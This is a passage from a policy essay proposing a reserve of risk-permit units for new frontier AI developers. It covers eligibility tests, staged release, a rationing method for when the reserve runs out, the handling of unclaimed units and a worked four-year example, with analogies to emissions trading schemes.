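If a spin-off could draw 5 units while its parent kept all 17, the same people would have 22 units for the same projects. A start-up founded by former staff is different, because they leave the incumbent's models and units behind. The American Conservative recounts that Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic. A rule barring former staff from the reserve would have excluded Anthropic, which later became a leading competitor. But if the founders take a trained model with them by agreement with their old employer, the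 authority should treat the start-up as a spin-off.

Firms with funding from incumbents are the hardest to judge. Banning all such funding would exclude many serious newcomers, because frontier AI costs so much and a few companies own much of the hardware. But an incumbent with only 10% of the shares might control a start-up if it could switch off the start-up's computers at a month's notice. The authority would need to check each firm's hardware contracts and loans as well as its shareholders, and repeat the check every year.

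An incumbent that wants to enter a new field can free up allowances by shrinking an old project. Åhman and colleagues describe a similar provision in Germany's carbon rules, which let the owner of a closed plant move its allowances to a new one that made comparable products, normally if the new plant opened within three months. Making incumbents use their own allowances may prevent some useful projects, but letting them use the reserve would leave less for the developers it is meant to help.

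### What a newcomer must do to keep its units

A newcomer should have to show that its project is safe enough before it gets any units, but the authority can't demand certainty. Campos and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a way to give strong safety guarantees for large language models. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the companies they scored stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Requiring either from newcomers would hold them to a standard that incumbents hadn't met.

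The American Conservative's objection that only rich, established companies can meet heavy safety rules also applies here. The authority can reduce this problem by paying for each newcomer's first assessment and judging its risk by the same rule it uses for incumbents.

The authority should set aside all 5 units when it approves a newcomer but release them in stages:

1. The newcomer may use 1 unit for small-scale training and tests.
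2. It may use 3 units for full-scale training and internal use, if the first tests go well.
3. It may use all 5 units when it releases the model to the public.

Setting aside the full award protects a newcomer from the reserve running out halfway through. The stages also roughly match the points at which Amodei wants companies to assess their risks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

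Someone outside the company has to confirm which stage it has reached. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's decision to delay a training run, points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. A newcomer could similarly claim to be running small tests while training a full-scale model, so an independent evaluator should have access to its records and computers.

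A deadline would stop newcomers from hoarding units. They might have one year to start work and another to begin full-scale training, after which unused units would return to the reserve. But a developer about to lose its units may be tempted to skip a safety test, so the deadline should be paused while it fixes a safety problem or waits for an assessor.

The authority should also ban newcomers from reselling reserved units. A reserve is meant to add developers, and free resale would let incumbents pay newcomers to stay out. For the same reason, the units should return to the reserve if an incumbent takes control of the newcomer. Many proposals for AI permits, by contrast, rely on sales. Bornstein and Bedi want small companies to profit from their efficiency by selling spare allowances. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues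 in which governments auction permits to build computing hardware and robots, let companies trade them, and pay the revenue to citizens. The paper notes that ownership would stay concentrated in a small group even though the public shared the proceeds.

Newcomers would join the ordinary rules when the authority next divides the budget. According to Åhman and colleagues, Germany guaranteed some new plants free allowances for up to 14 years, but that would be far too long for AI. A four-year period is more suitable, though a newcomer that arrived in its last month could sell its units almost immediately. The resale ban should therefore last at least two years from the award.

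The authority should also announce in advance that each newcomer will keep 5 units at the next division. Neuhoff, Keats Martínez and Sato (2006) warned in *Allocation, incentives and distortions* that power companies may change what they do today if they expect it to affect their future allowances.

### When the reserve runs out

Suppose 5 units remain and two suitable newcomers each need 5. The authority could serve them in order, cut both awards, take units from incumbents, or make one newcomer wait until the authority next divides the budget.

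| Method | First newcomer | Second newcomer | Each incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 5 | 0 unless units come free | 17 |
| Proportional cut | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17 |
| Surrender by incumbents | 5 | 5 after a notice period | 16 |
| Wait for the next division | 5 | 5 after up to four years | 17 until then |

Under *New entrants' reserve*, part of Britain's emissions trading law, an applicant's place in the queue generally depends on when it submitted enough information for officials to calculate its award. This prevents a company from holding a place with an empty form, but it still favors those that apply quickly.

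The United States cuts new units' allowances proportionally in one of its nitrogen oxide programmes, according to *CSAPR NOX Ozone Season Group 3 allowance allocations to new units* in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR). In AI, as noted earlier, such cuts might leave both developers unable to start.

New York combines the two methods by serving plants in the order they apply, but treating requests from the same calendar quarter as simultaneous and cutting them proportionally (N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs.). An AI authority could copy the quarterly window but draw lots among applicants that pass the assessment, instead of cutting their requests. Newcomers would then have no reason to rush an application to beat a rival by a day, and the winner would get enough units to start.

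The loser of the draw could still wait years, which is the best argument for taking some units from incumbents. The EU has a rule of this kind for its free allowances. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* explains that a correction factor can reduce every plant's award if requests exceed the supply, although no cut was needed for 2021–2025. But according to Åhman and colleagues, the Commission stopped several governments from confiscating allowances partway through a trading period because it thought the uncertainty would harm investment.

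Incumbents could plan for a surrender of units if the authority limited it in advance. For example, each might have to give up at most one unit per four-year period, with a year's notice. Together with the reserve of 15, this would cover four newcomers, which is enough in 95% of periods at the expected rate of arrival. A reserve of 20 would cover the same number, but every incumbent would have one unit fewer from the start. With the surrender rule, they would lose that unit only if a fourth newcomer arrived, a 14% chance. The fourth newcomer might have to wait a year, but it would know when its units were coming.

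### What to do with unclaimed units

Suppose one newcomer has taken 5 units and nobody has claimed the other 10. If the authority cancels those 10 for the year, total permitted risk falls to 90 units. If it auctions them or returns them to the incumbents, the total goes back up to 100.

If the authority returned the 10 units to the incumbents, as the US nitrogen oxide programme does with its leftovers, each would get two more. Incumbents would then have a reason to oppose newcomers, because each incumbent would gain a unit whenever the authority rejected a newcomer. They might challenge applications in court or exaggerate a newcomer's dangers to the assessors.

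An auction would raise $50 million at the earlier price of $5 million per unit, but the authority would then profit from turning newcomers away. British law allows the government to auction allowances from its new-entrant reserve even if this leaves none for new plants. The EU has repeatedly used its reserve for other purposes, which shows how tempting such a pool can be. An auction in January could also leave a newcomer that arrived in June without units until the following year.

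Cancelling unused units is the best choice for a reserve meant to keep a place open for newcomers, because neither the incumbents nor the authority gains when the place stays empty. If about 10 units are idle in an average year and each is worth $5 million, cancellation costs developers roughly $50 million a year in permitted activity. In return, the public faces a lower risk, although it had not asked for that reduction.

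### Four years and three applicants

Suppose the authority adopts the reserve of 15 and gives each incumbent 17 units, or 85 in total. Aster, an independent start-up, applies in the first year and passes its assessment. The authority sets aside 5 units and releases one.

Birch applies in the second year. Its founders own 90% of the shares and an incumbent owns 10%, so it passes the ownership test and receives its first unit. At the next annual check, an evaluator finds a side agreement that gives the incumbent exclusive use of Birch's models and the right to replace its managers. The authority cancels the award at the start of the third year. Cedar, another independent start-up, then applies and qualifies.

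| Year | Incumbents | Aster | Birch | Cedar | Set aside but not released | Unclaimed | Permitted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 86 |
| 2 | 85 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 89 |
| 3 | 85 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 91 |
| 4 | 85 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 93 |

The permitted risk is the sum of the units that developers may use, and it never exceeds 93. Birch's deception doesn't push this total over the budget, but it takes a place in the reserve from a real newcomer. If the reserve had been only 10 units, Aster and Birch would have claimed all of it, and Cedar would have had to wait unless someone had discovered the side agreement.

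Staged release limited the damage, because Birch's owner could use only one extra unit instead of five. When Birch loses its award, it must stop work or use its parent's units. The five units then become available to others. British law similarly treats wrongly awarded allowances as never having left the reserve once a company returns them. The US programme also takes back allowances from ineligible recipients, but only if officials discover the mistake before they settle that season's accounts.

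Taking back the units wouldn't be enough to deter an incumbent, because it would have lost little by trying. If the authority catches half of all disguised subsidiaries, the fine has to be at least as large as the profit from one that escapes. The fine should apply even if the authority discovers the subsidiary after the year's accounts close.

In the fifth year, Aster and Cedar join the main list with 5 units each. If the authority wants another reserve of 15, it has 75 units left for the original incumbents, or 15 each:

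5 × 15 + 2 × 5 + 15 = 100

Each original incumbent loses two units, but would lose fewer if a developer had closed in the meantime or the authority now expected fewer newcomers.

### Separate reserves for firms and states

A national authority needs only one reserve, but a treaty also has to provide for latecomer states. If companies and states drew on the same 15 units, start-ups in rich countries might claim all of them before a latecomer state had trained its first engineers. Keeping 10 units for companies and 5 for states would prevent this.

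Dividing a reserve makes it less flexible, however. Suppose that three-quarters of the expected newcomers are independent companies and the rest are developers backed by latecomer states. A shared reserve of 15 still has an 86% chance of being enough. With separate reserves of 10 for the companies and 5 for the state-backed developers, the chance that both are enough falls to 74%, because one group may need an extra place while the other has one unused.

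The US nitrogen oxide programme reduced this waste in 2021 and 2022, when it kept a separate reserve for new plants in certain areas of Indian country. Any allowances left in that reserve went to the state's general reserve for new plants before existing plants could receive them. A treaty could similarly let companies apply for unclaimed state units in the fourth year, just before the next division. If companies could apply earlier, they might take units that the treaty had promised to a slower state.

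Each developer should be able to draw on only one reserve. Otherwise, a company could claim 5 units as an independent firm and another 5 through a sponsoring state. The control test should apply to both reserves, since foreign-owned contractors captured much of the seabed reserved for developing countries.

### The case against any reserve

A reserve withholds risk allowances from developers that the authority has already judged safe enough. Suppose an incumbent has 17 units and wants to run a medical project that has passed its assessment but would need 3 more. Without a reserve, the incumbent would have had 20 units and could have gone ahead. With a reserve, it must buy units from another incumbent or drop the project. If it drops the project, patients lose a treatment while about 10 units sit unused, held for a company that may never exist.

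This is a strong objection to a large reserve, and to any reserve if newcomers are rare. It is weaker if incumbents could make room by improving their safeguards. It also depends on incumbents using the extra units for something as valuable as the medical project, but they might use them for minor improvements to a chatbot.

The other objection is that a reserve encourages entry for its own sake, as Ellerman found in his model of free carbon allowances. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if Europe kept its first rules for new power plants, investment would shift from gas and renewables to coal, emissions would rise by 40 million tonnes a year in the long term, and the economic loss would be almost €5 billion at a carbon price of €20. *New Entrant Allocation in the Nordic Energy Sectors* also favoured giving new plants no free allowances, as long as the rules for existing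 plants changed too.

That condition matters because ending free awards only for newcomers would leave the incumbents' advantage in place. Free units are also a smaller temptation in AI than they were in electricity. At $5 million each, 5 units a year for four years would be worth $100 million, which is little compared with a data centre that costs tens of billions. A resale ban would stop companies from entering just to sell their free units. The authority could also remove the subsidy altogether by still reserving units for newcomers but charging them the latest auction price.

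The best alternative to a reserve is to rely entirely on incumbents giving up units. Each of the five incumbents would start with 20 units and give up one, with a year's notice, whenever a newcomer qualified. This would supply the 5 units the newcomer needed, and no units would go unused while the authority waited for someone to apply. But the incumbents would fight the cut, as they would in the first example of a sixth developer. If the authority could reliably collect the units within a year, it wouldn't need a reserve.
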